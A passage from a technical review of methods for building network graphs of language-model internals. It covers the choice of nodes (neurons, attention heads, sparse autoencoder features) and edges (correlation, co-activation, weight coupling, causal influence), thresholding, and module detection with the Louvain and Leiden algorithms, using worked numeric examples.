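Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied how roles change using prompts that state which links exist between three points, A, B and C. One instruction asks whether A links to B, and another asks whether B links to C. By adding a vector to the residual stream at an early layer, they made Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answer the second question while the written instruction still asked the first. They measured all 672 attention heads in Gemma and all 1,600 in Qwen, and found that heads shifted their response from the A-B link to the B-C link, with larger shifts in deeper layers.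 A graph that pools prompts from both tasks would average over these roles and might describe neither task well.

Experts are easy to observe, because a researcher can record which ones the model selects for each token. Each contains many neurons, though, so an expert may have several functions. The selection also creates correlations, because choosing one expert leaves fewer places for the others. If a layer uses two of its eight experts for each token, and uses all eight equally often, the average correlation between the use of any two is −1/7, whatever the experts do. A researcher has to subtract this baseline before interpreting negative connections.

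### Superposition

Neurons are the smallest units with fixed boundaries, but the usual objection to using them is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a mention of Finland. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, explains that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Activating one feature then partly activates others.

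For example, four neurons form six pairs, so they can store six features if each feature activates a different pair. This works as long as only one feature is present at a time. If the feature on neurons 1 and 2 occurs together with the feature on neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active, but the features on 1 and 3 and on 2 and 4 would together produce the same activity. Superposition therefore suits features that are rare and seldom occur together, which is true of most facts about the world.

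Dividing the four neurons into two modules of two puts one complete feature in each module and splits the other four features between the modules. Every neuron takes part in three features, but an ordinary division assigns it to one module. No other division into two pairs keeps more features whole, because the features share neurons.

Superposition also distorts the participation coefficient, P. A neuron with half its links in a grammar module and half in a geography module has P = 0.5. P is the same whether the neuron combines the two kinds of information, as neuroscientists expect a connector to do, or processes only grammar on some prompts and only geography on others.

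### Sparse features as a remedy

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by giving each feature its own unit. It is a separate network, trained on activations that researchers record from the language model:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

h is a recorded activation vector, z holds the feature activations, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The function σ keeps z non-negative and mostly zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible, and each column of W_dec becomes the direction of one feature. In the common TopK type, only the k largest entries of z stay active. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) encode GPT-2's 768-entry vectors with 16,384 features, of which 64 are active on any token.

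A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder's features replace the neurons as a description of what the MLP computes. Grindrod notes that the two methods often find similar features, although a transcoder should put more weight on the aspects of the input that the MLP uses.

In principle, sparse features don't depend on the choice of axes in the residual stream, because rotating the stream would rotate the learned directions with it. Many also have a readable meaning, such as "text about Texas". Their weaknesses as graph nodes are that they change with the dictionary size and the random seed, and that they don't completely reconstruct the activations.

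The dictionary is the full set of features, and the researcher chooses its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because one active feature is sparser than two. When they moved features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one, some improved its reconstruction by adding information it lacked, while others recombined information it already had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

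Dividing one feature into several adds nodes to its module, and P depends on module size, so the choice of dictionary may affect how much a node looks like a connector. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. For graph work, it would also be worth checking whether the same modules appear at each size.

### How well features reproduce

Two autoencoders can learn different features even when they have the same size and training data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two on Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, and only 30% of the features appeared in both. The overlap was greater for smaller models and smaller dictionaries.

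Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. With 64 active features per token, 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off near 8% after ten billion tokens. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active features as TopK does, had 76–81% stable features and under 1% unstable ones. But it explained only 83–86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

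In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that 64%, 56% and 3% of features were stable on the small model Pythia-70m with 64, 128 and 256 active features. The last figure is so low partly because most features in that dictionary rarely or never activated, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

These percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies define stability differently. Lim and colleagues counted a feature as stable if it reappeared in two other runs, while Gerasimov and colleagues required it to reappear in nearly all of 95. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter test that compares the weights that detect a feature as well as its direction. Still, a module of sparse features could consist largely of nodes that would not appear in another run.

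The damage may be smaller than the percentages suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable features, the reconstruction barely changed, even though they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The researchers found a possible explanation using artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while those inside it reappeared about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, so the choice of axes is again arbitrary, this time within the dictionary. For these features, the shared region may be a better unit than any one direction in it.

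A readable label doesn't show that a feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic explanations of the features could still score highly, although few of the features were stable. Repeating the training is a better check, but it takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues instead predicted stability from six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single predictor was a feature's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours. Features with close neighbours were more stable than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. Selecting only stable features will therefore tend to favour those with close neighbours, which could raise modularity if the graph links features with similar directions.

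Even a stable dictionary leaves out part of the activations. In GPT-2, the dictionary explained 89% of the variance and left 11% in an error term. If researchers drop this term, their graph describes an approximation of the model. If they add it as a node, that node contains whatever the dictionary missed, so it may have links to every module without having any function.

A graph of features also has far more connections than the model has weights. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer transformer as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which raises the number of weights from 2.9 million to about 331 million.

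### The case for neurons

Researchers accepted these drawbacks partly because they believed that circuits, the sets of units that each account for one behaviour, were much larger and harder to read when built from neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They scored each unit's contribution to the choice of verb, kept the highest-scoring units, and set the others to their average activation. With a good circuit, the model still makes the same choice when only the circuit's units remain, and no longer does when those units are removed.

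Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's output coordinates, the baseline that earlier work had used for sparse features. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because neurons sit at the nonlinearity and have a privileged basis, while the output coordinates do not. With a standard scoring method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than sparse features. RelP, a newer method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when computing the scores, removed this difference. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

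This is good evidence that neurons can serve as units. They also need no second network and leave no error term. It is weaker evidence that each neuron belongs in one module. A neuron could be among the 200 for verb agreement and among the 200 for some unrelated behaviour, and testing one behaviour at a time would not reveal the overlap. Superposition remains a problem for a graph of many behaviours, but much less so for a graph of a single task. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task with templated sentences, so harder behaviours may need more neurons.

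### Pieces of weights and clusters of features

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights instead of the activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each piece detects one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c. Δ is a small remainder. Training favours pieces such that few are needed on any token. The others must be removable in any combination, including combinations that an algorithm selects to do the most damage. In the attention layers, this produced pieces that span several heads, which supports the concern that a head is sometimes the wrong unit. The pieces also split less than transcoder features do. So far, Braun and colleagues have applied the method only to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, far smaller than the models in most graph studies.

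Clusters reduce the number of nodes by merging units that behave alike, much as the regions of a brain atlas do. NeuroCogMap, for example, uses clusters of sparse features. If unstable features share a reproducible region, merging them could give more reliable nodes than the features themselves. But a cluster is already a kind of module, so when researchers merge features that are active together and then link the clusters by correlation, the clustering partly determines the modules that the modularity algorithm is supposed to find.

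## Choosing the connections

The 672 attention heads of Gemma-2-9B form 225,456 pairs, and a researcher has to decide which of them count as connected. Five kinds of edge are common, and each represents a different relationship between two units.

| Edge | Question | Has a direction | Has a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of activations | Do the two units rise and fall together? | No | Yes |
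| Co-activation of sparse features | Do the two features occur in the same passages? | No | Depends on the formula |
| Canonical correlation | Does some combination of one head's entries rise and fall with some combination of the other's? | No | No |
| Alignment of weights | Does one unit write in a direction that the other reads? | Yes | Usually not |
| Causal influence | Does changing one unit change the other? | Yes | Yes |

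Correlation, co-activation and canonical correlation are forms of functional connectivity. Alignment of weights is structural connectivity, and causal influence is effective connectivity.

### Correlation of activations

The simplest edge is the Pearson correlation between the activations of two units:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_i(t)-\bar a_i)(a_j(t)-\bar a_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_i(t)-\bar a_i)^2\,\sum_t (a_j(t)-\bar a_j)^2}}$$

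where a_i(t) is the activation of unit i on observation t, and the bar marks its mean. An observation can be a token or a whole prompt. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) correlates neurons across the tokens of a single input, and graph probing, the method of *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025), also follows activity token by token.

Correlating units over tokens rather than prompts can reverse the result. Suppose that every prompt has five tokens and that half of the prompts ask for a capital, as in "The capital of Finland is". One unit is active only on the country's name and another only on the final "is", and neither is active on the other prompts. Over tokens, each unit is active a tenth of the time and never together with the other, so their correlation is −0.11. If each unit's activity is first averaged over each prompt, both units are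 active on the same prompts and their correlation is 1. Two units that handle successive steps of factual recall could therefore look unrelated in a graph built from correlations over tokens.

Correlation also detects only linear dependence. Mutual information captures nonlinear dependence too, and some researchers split it into information that two units share and information available only from both together. Simpson and colleagues doubt that nonlinear measures add much for brain scans, because these measures are more sensitive to noise and correlation works well when the nonlinearity is mild.

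### Co-activation of sparse features

A sparse feature is inactive on most tokens, so researchers often count how many times two features occur together instead of correlating their activation values. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) did this for about 16,000 features from one layer of Gemma-2-2b. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) counts co-occurrence within sentences instead of blocks.

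Li and colleagues compared five formulas for turning such counts into edge weights:

- The Jaccard similarity is the number of blocks with both features, divided by the number with at least one.
- The Dice coefficient is twice the number with both, divided by the sum of the two features' separate counts.
- The overlap coefficient is the number with both, divided by the count of the rarer feature.
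- The simple matching coefficient is the share of blocks in which the features are both present or both absent.
- The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the two features when each block counts as 1 or 0.

They can disagree badly, as three invented pairs of features over 1,000 blocks show:

| Pair of features | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Matching | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each in 10 blocks, never together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
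| One in 100 blocks, the other in 10 of those | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Each in 500 blocks, independently | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Simple matching gives its highest score to two features that never occur together, because it counts shared absence as agreement. Jaccard, Dice and overlap give substantial weights to two common features that occur together only by chance. Phi subtracts the co-occurrence expected by chance, which makes it the safest default. In Li and colleagues' data, phi also agreed best with the geometry of the features' directions, although every formula produced the same group of features for code and mathematics.

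Measuring connections between rare features takes a lot of text. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counted pairs of features from adjacent layers that fired together ten times or fewer. For one pair of layers, at least 96% of the feature pairs had fired together that rarely after two million tokens, and 86% after ten million. A missing edge in a graph based on co-firing may therefore only mean that the sample was too small.

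### Canonical correlation between heads

Because the axes of an attention head's vectors are arbitrary, correlating individual entries makes little sense. Canonical correlation analysis avoids the problem by searching over all combinations of entries:

$$\rho = \max_{u,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xu,\ Yv)$$

X and Y hold the vectors of the two heads, with one row per prompt, and u and v are the weights of the two combinations. After finding the best pair of combinations, the method looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Rotating either head's axes does not change the correlations. If each head produced a single number, ρ would be the absolute value of the Pearson correlation. *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph over heads in this way, using the query vectors that determine where each head attends.

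Searching over so many combinations will find some correlation even between unrelated heads. With 128 entries per head and 400 prompts, the average squared canonical correlation between two independent heads is about 128/399, or 0.32, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.57. With 40,000 prompts, the equivalent correlation would be 0.06. Shuffling the prompts of one head and repeating the calculation gives the chance level for a particular dataset.

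### The shared-input problem

Two neurons that both respond to Nordic capitals can correlate without affecting each other. To see how strongly, suppose that two units x and y each equal a common signal s plus their own independent noise:

$$x = s + e_1, \qquad y = s + e_2$$

If the signal and both noises have variance 1, x and y each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. If the signal has four times the variance of each noise, the correlation is 0.8. Fifty units that follow the same signal have 1,225 such pairwise correlations, enough to form a dense module even though no unit affects any other.

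Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with recordings of real neurons. *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals* (2025) describes a co-input graph, AAᵀ, where A is the matrix of connections from each source to each neuron. If two neurons each receive three of the same inputs with weight 1, their entry in the co-input graph is 3, whether or not a synapse joins them. According to the paper, connections inferred from a model's attention often reflect such shared inputs.

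Partial correlation is the standard remedy. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the steps for a different use: predict each of the two variables from the control variables by linear regression, subtract the predictions, and correlate what remains. With a single control variable s, this is the same as

$$r_{xy\cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}\,r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}}$$

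In the example, x and y each correlate with s at about 0.71. The product of these two correlations is 0.5, the same as the correlation between x and y, so the partial correlation between x and y given s is zero and the false edge disappears.

This works because s is available. If the researcher has only a third unit that also equals s plus noise, all three correlations are 0.5, and the partial correlation of the first two units given the third is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Controlling for more such units lowers the value further. In a group of 100 units that follow the same signal, the partial correlation of any two, given the other 98, is 0.01. A value this low is right if an edge should mean a direct connection, but it hides a group that someone looking for units with a common role might want to find.

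Partial correlation can also create edges. Suppose x and y are independent units with equal variance, and a later unit equals x + y plus noise of the same variance. The correlation between x and y is zero, but controlling for the later unit makes it −0.5, because for a given value of that unit, a higher x suggests a lower y. Many software packages control for every other unit by inverting the covariance matrix, and in a transformer those units include ones further downstream. Controlling only for units in earlier layers is safer.

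Simpson and colleagues prefer partial to ordinary correlation for brain networks because it better separates direct from indirect connections, but it needs plenty of data. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) compared how well the two worked for making predictions from brain scans. Partial correlation never did better, and it did much worse where brain regions far outnumbered time points. The need for data is less of a problem for a graph of 672 heads, because researchers can run a language model on as much text as they like.

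### Common signals in a language model

The residual stream makes shared input unavoidable. In GPT-2, the vector that a layer receives for token i is

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c}\Delta_c(i)$$

where emb(t_i) depends only on which token it is, pos(i) only on its position, and each Δ_c(i) is what an earlier head or neuron has added. Every unit in the layer receives this same vector.

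Token identity is a common signal throughout the model. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, heads and neurons in every layer of GPT-2 read the token embedding more than chance alignment would predict, and this tendency grows with depth among neurons. A token's identity also determines its frequency, so two units that both respond to rare words will correlate even if the words are otherwise unrelated. Word length can have the same effect. Li and colleagues found that the direction along which words varied most in the first layer of Gemma-2-2b mainly tracked their length.

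Position is a more local signal in GPT-2. Heads in the second and third layers read the positional embedding strongly, while almost all other heads are less aligned with it than expected by chance. Later units can still get positional information indirectly, from the output of those early heads.

Topic may matter most for graphs of features. When Li and colleagues divided their co-activation graph in two, one part was active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Dividing it into three mostly split the English part into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. These groups are real, but the mixture of documents would be enough to produce them even if no feature affected another.

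Shared influences on activity are easier to correct for in language models than in brains, because the researcher knows every token, its position and the document it came from. Subtracting a unit's average activation at each position removes the effect of position, and the same method works for common tokens and for documents. Topic is harder to remove safely. If a group of units retrieves facts about countries, it will be active in documents about countries, so subtracting each document's average may remove the activity the graph was meant to show. No correction to the correlation between two units can show whether they cooperate on a topic or merely respond to it.

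### Alignment of weights

Weights avoid shared input, because they show where information can pass directly. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* scores each pair of units with a coupling coefficient:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

The earlier unit writes to the residual stream through the matrix W, and the later unit reads from it through the matrix R. The bars denote the size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. If the first writes along (1, 0) and the second reads along (0.6, 0.8), C is 0.6.

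For random orientations, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. GPT-2's stream has 768 entries, which corresponds to a C of 0.036. Of the 620 million neuron pairs in the model, 140,927 have a C of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

An earlier head can connect to a later one in three ways, by affecting what the later head looks for, which tokens match, or what it copies. For the token-matching connection, 55% of head pairs in GPT-2 are coupled well above chance and 34% well below chance. In the pairs below chance, the directions the earlier head writes to and the later head reads from are closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. This pattern develops later in training than the strong couplings.

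A graph of weights covers every prompt, but it shows only what could pass between two units. Dividing by the sizes of W and R lets a head that writes almost nothing score as high as one that dominates the stream. Taking the absolute value hides whether one neuron excites or suppresses another. Still, the structural edges correspond to some shared activity. On ordinary text, neuron pairs with a C of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

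### Causal influence

In a transformer, unlike a brain, a researcher can change any unit and observe how the others respond.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, start from activation patching. They take a prompt that GPT-2 should complete with a particular name, and a corrupted version that breaks this behaviour. They run GPT-2 on the corrupted prompt, replace one internal activation with its value from the original prompt, and record how much the correct name's score recovers. Each node is a position in the residual stream, given by a layer and a token.

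They define three edges from these effects. The co-influence edge is the correlation of two nodes' effects across prompts, and the partial-correlation edge removes what the other nodes explain. The direct-influence edge is the effect of restoring both nodes minus the effect of restoring the earlier one alone:

$$w(u \to v) = \mathrm{mean}\,(E_{u,v} - E_u)$$

In simple cases, a large weight doesn't show that v passes on part of u's effect, although Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri treat it as a sign of this. If v depends only on u and carries all of u's effect, restoring u also restores v, and the weight is zero. If u and v are unrelated and each adds 1 to the score, the weight is 1. Measuring how v itself responds to a change in u avoids this problem.

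They measured activation influence for a sample of 50 edges per group. Edges with high co-influence averaged 0.373 and those with high partial correlation 0.305, compared with 0.122 for random edges. This suggests that these two methods, which take less compute, can pick candidates for a causal test. However, both correlate the effects of interventions, so the result does not show that correlations between ordinary activations work as well.

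Patching every pair of nodes takes a separate run for each pair. Perturbing one unit and recording all later ones in the same run takes far fewer runs. Perturbing each of Gemma's 672 heads once in each direction takes 1,344 runs per prompt and covers all 220,416 pairs of heads in different layers. Doing the same for its neurons would take 1.2 million runs per prompt. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) leaves out edges between individual neurons because computing them is infeasible.

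### Thresholds and density

All of these methods give a number for nearly every pair, and most studies then discard the weak edges. They can use a fixed cut-off, such as a correlation of 0.3, or a fixed density, which is the share of possible edges that the graph keeps. At 10% density, a graph of 672 heads keeps the strongest 22,546 edges, and each head has 67 edges on average.

A fixed cut-off makes graphs hard to compare. If a common signal raises all correlations on one set of prompts, the graph for those prompts gets more edges, and extra edges shorten paths and raise global efficiency however they are arranged. A fixed density removes this difference in edge count but, as Simpson and colleagues point out, can turn insignificant correlations into edges in a weakly correlated network and drop significant ones in a strongly correlated network. It also gives 22,546 edges even when the correlations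 are pure noise.

Statistical significance alone is not a good substitute. If no two heads were related, a test at the 5% level would still pass about 11,300 of the 225,456 pairs, half as many as a 10% graph contains. Mheich, Wendling and Hassan (2019), in *Brain network similarity*, therefore advise correcting for the number of tests when comparing brain networks edge by edge. With a million independent tokens, even a correlation as weak as 0.002 is significant. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* also found too many significant connections when it tested weights, with nearly half of GPT-2's head connections significantly stronger than random ones. It instead compared each connection with others of the same type and layer distance, and kept 1,051 of 28,512.

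The eight-node graph shows how much depends on the cut-off. Suppose that correlations are 0.6 within each group of four, 0.4 between nodes 4 and 5, and 0.2 between all other pairs in different groups. With the original two modules, the measures are:

| Cut-off | Edges | Density | Q | P of node 4 | Global efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 43% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 46% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
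| 0.1 | 28 | 100% | −0.07 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Node 4 stands out as a connector only at the middle cut-off. At the highest it has no links outside its module, and at the lowest every node has the same P. Researchers should therefore report their measures over a range of densities and check whether the same units still rank near the top. If they use a single density, they should explain why, especially if they chose it after trying several, as Huang and colleagues did with 25%.

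The same density also means different things for graphs of different sizes. Simpson and colleagues describe a method that keeps log n / log k constant, where n is the number of nodes and k the average number of edges per node. This ratio approximates the average distance between nodes in a random graph. A graph of 672 heads at 10% density has a ratio of 1.55, and a graph of the 14,336 neurons in one layer has the same ratio at about 3.4% density.

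Discarding weak edges can remove most of the units from the analysis. If 212 heads all correlate strongly with one another, the 22,366 edges among them take up almost the entire 10% allowance, leaving most of the other 460 heads with no edges. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri instead keep each node's five strongest outgoing edges. Every node with at least five later nodes to link to keeps five edges, but a node with only weak connections looks as well connected as any other.

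Keeping all edges with their weights avoids the cut-off, but many weak edges can together have too much influence. Suppose the 672 heads form ten modules of about 67 heads, and one head correlates at 0.5 with the 66 others in its module and at 0.05 with the remaining 605. The weak edges add up to 30, nearly as much as the 33 from the strong ones. Including them raises the head's participation coefficient from 0 to 0.70, although a correlation of 0.05 might be noise.

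When researchers rank correlations from highest to lowest and keep the top 10%, they lose the negative edges. Ranking by absolute value keeps them, but modularity and participation then need formulas that handle negative weights. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri rank by absolute value and retain the sign, because an edge that suppresses a later node differs from one that activates it.

### Edges that change with the task

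Even a well-measured edge can depend on what the model is doing. Mohapatra and Bassett measured influence in five open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Falcon-H1. Each prompt lists the links between points A, B and C. Depending on the instruction, the model must judge either whether A links to B and B links to C, which would make a path, or whether A links directly to C. The listed links stay the same under both instructions, and the comparison uses only prompts for which the two instructions require opposite answers.

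In each model they chose three attention heads at increasing depth, H1 to H3, and one later site in the residual stream. They shifted a head's output by δ = 2 standard deviations in each direction and measured the response at every later site:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Here z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are the activations of site j after the positive and negative shifts of head i. The shifts and responses are both measured along a direction that separates the two instructions, in units of that site's standard deviation. The rest of the model runs as usual, so the influence includes effects that pass through other units.

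In the smaller Falcon model, H1's influence on H2 was −0.0145 under the path instruction and 0.0010 under the direct-link instruction. Its influence on H3 rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238, while its influence on the residual site fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346. A graph that averaged the two tasks would give the edge from H1 to H2 a weight of −0.0067, which doesn't describe either task.

Mohapatra and Bassett also measured importance in the four other models, by replacing a site's activation with its average and recording how much the score of the correct answer fell relative to the wrong one. The six influences and the four importances each form a profile, and the angle between the profiles for the two tasks shows how much the pattern changes. Influence profiles rotated more than importance profiles in all four models. But the residual site accounted for at least 97.8% of the squared length of the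 importance profiles, which left them little room to rotate. Without that site, the result was mixed:

| Model | Influence angle minus importance angle, all sites | Influence angle, heads only | Importance angle, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2° | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0° | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2° | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.8° | 8.5° | 12.7° |

For heads alone, the confidence interval for the difference included zero in every model, so the claim that influence changes more than importance is weak for a graph of heads. An angle also doesn't measure overall strength. In Gemma, the influence of H2 on H3 grew between the tasks, but the pattern among the three heads barely rotated.

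The evidence from prediction is more direct. When Mohapatra and Bassett used their early-layer edit to switch Gemma and Qwen from a question about one link to a question about another, the influence profile moved most of the way towards that of the other task, with the squared distance falling by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen. For each prompt, they then built one linear map before the edit and one after it, each predicting the change in H3 from a change in H2:

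$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{b_k a_k^{T}}{\lVert a_k\rVert^2}$$

where a_k is the measured change in H2's output for the k-th test perturbation and b_k the resulting change in H3's. They tested the maps on a separate intervention that gave H2 the output it would have had if one fact were different. The map for the current task had a mean squared error 53.6% lower than the average of the two maps in Gemma, and 5.0% lower in Qwen.

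The average of the two maps represents a single fixed graph, so in Gemma such a graph would lose much of what determines how H3 responds. The evidence for this is much weaker in Qwen, where even the task-specific map had only 19% less error than a prediction of no change, compared with 82% less in Gemma. The researchers also tested the maps on the same prompts they used to make them, so it is unclear whether one map per task would work on new prompts.

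If edges change in this way, two tasks can use the same heads and differ mainly in the connections between those heads. A graph of weights cannot show this difference, because the weights are the same for both tasks. A correlation graph that pools prompts from both tasks averages the difference out. To compare tasks, a researcher should build a separate graph for each, with the same nodes and density.

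How common such changes are across a whole model is unknown. Three heads have only three edges between them, out of 220,416 possible edges between heads in Gemma, and the selection favoured heads that contributed to the answer. Even these heads each contributed little to the task switch. Restoring H2 or H3 to its output before the edit reversed at most 1.6% of the shift in the answer.

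## Dividing the graph into modules

After defining a graph's nodes and edges, researchers usually look for the division into modules with the highest modularity, Q. Even eight nodes have 4,140 possible divisions, and the 672 heads of Gemma-2-9B have far more than any computer could check. Researchers therefore use algorithms that start from a poor division and improve it step by step.

### The Louvain algorithm

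*Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) proposed the best-known of these algorithms, which had no name at first. A 2023 retrospective with the same main title traces the term "Louvain method" to an article from September 2009.

Each node starts as a module of its own. The algorithm takes the nodes one at a time, removes each from its module, and computes how much Q would rise if the node joined the module of one of its neighbours:

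$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{iC}}{L} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i\, d_C}{2L^2}$$

Here k_iC is the number of edges from node i to module C, k_i is the node's degree, d_C is the sum of the degrees in C, L is the number of edges in the graph, and γ is the resolution parameter. Node i joins the module with the largest gain, or stays in a module by itself if no gain is positive.

In the eight-node graph with two groups of four, L is 13. Taking the nodes in order with γ = 1, node 1 would raise Q by 0.050 by joining node 2 or node 3, but only by 0.041 by joining node 4, because node 4 has a higher degree. If node 1 joins node 2, nodes 3 and 4 then join them. Node 5 would lower Q by 0.077 if it joined this group, so it joins node 6 instead. On node 6's turn, joining node 7 raises Q more than staying with node 5, so node 6 moves. Node 8 joins nodes 6 and 7, and node 5 joins these three on the second round. Q is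 then 0.423, and no single move raises it further.

The algorithm then shrinks each module to a single node, adds up the edge weights between modules, and repeats the procedure on the smaller graph. Here, merging the two modules would lower Q by 0.423, so the algorithm stops. In larger graphs it may continue for several rounds, producing modules made of smaller modules.

The method is fast. Blondel and colleagues used it to divide a network of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. They also divided a network of 2.6 million Belgian phone customers and checked the result against the customers' languages. Of the 36 communities with more than 10,000 members, all but one had over 85% of members speaking the same language.

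The karate club split into two groups, but the algorithm finds four communities in it. A division with a high Q is not necessarily the one that matters for a given purpose.

### The Leiden algorithm

Louvain can produce modules that are internally disconnected. Suppose nodes 1 to 3 and nodes 4 to 6 are in the same module only because both groups link to node 0. If Louvain later moves node 0 to a better module, the two groups are no longer connected within their own module. The remaining nodes may all stay, because Louvain moves one node at a time and each may still have most of its links to its own group. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Running Louvain again from its own result raises Q but makes this problem worse, because more bridging nodes move away.

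Their Leiden algorithm adds a refinement step between moving the nodes and shrinking the modules:

1. It moves single nodes between modules, as Louvain does, but after the first round it revisits only nodes whose neighbours have moved.
2. Inside each module, it starts again with every node alone and merges nodes into well-connected parts. It chooses at random among the merges that raise Q, favouring larger gains.
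3. It shrinks these parts, rather than whole modules, to single nodes. Parts of the same module start the next round together but can now separate.

In the example, Leiden would split the two groups into separate parts, which it could then assign to different communities. Traag and colleagues prove that Leiden's communities are always connected. Leiden also finds somewhat better divisions than Louvain. On a network of 317,080 nodes, its best Q was 0.839, compared with 0.826 for Louvain.

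The difference matters most for sparse graphs. In a graph that keeps an edge between every pair of units, no module can be disconnected, though its parts may be only weakly linked. Leiden is the safer default, but when it maximises Q it still has Q's faults.

### Small modules disappear in large graphs

Merging two modules raises Q whenever the number of links between them exceeds γ times the number expected by chance, which is d₁d₂/2L for modules with degree sums d₁ and d₂. As the rest of the graph grows, L increases and the expected number falls. Two clearly separate modules can then merge because of nodes unrelated to either, an effect called the resolution limit.

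Blondel and colleagues illustrate modularity's resolution limit with a ring of 30 cliques. Each clique has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link to the next clique on each side. The degree sum of a clique is 22 and the ring has 330 edges, so the expected number of links between two cliques is 22²/660 = 0.73. The one actual link between neighbours exceeds this, so merging them in pairs raises Q from 0.876 to 0.888. In a ring of 20 cliques, the expected number is 1.1, which exceeds the one actual link, so the cliques stay separate. A module in a graph of attention heads could likewise be merged with another when a researcher adds several hundred unrelated heads.

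Louvain's first round finds the 30 cliques, but its second round merges them. Blondel and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the intermediate divisions as well as the final one.

Another option is to replace modularity with the Constant Potts Model, which Traag and colleagues describe. It compares the edges in a module with a fixed density instead of a chance level that depends on the whole graph:

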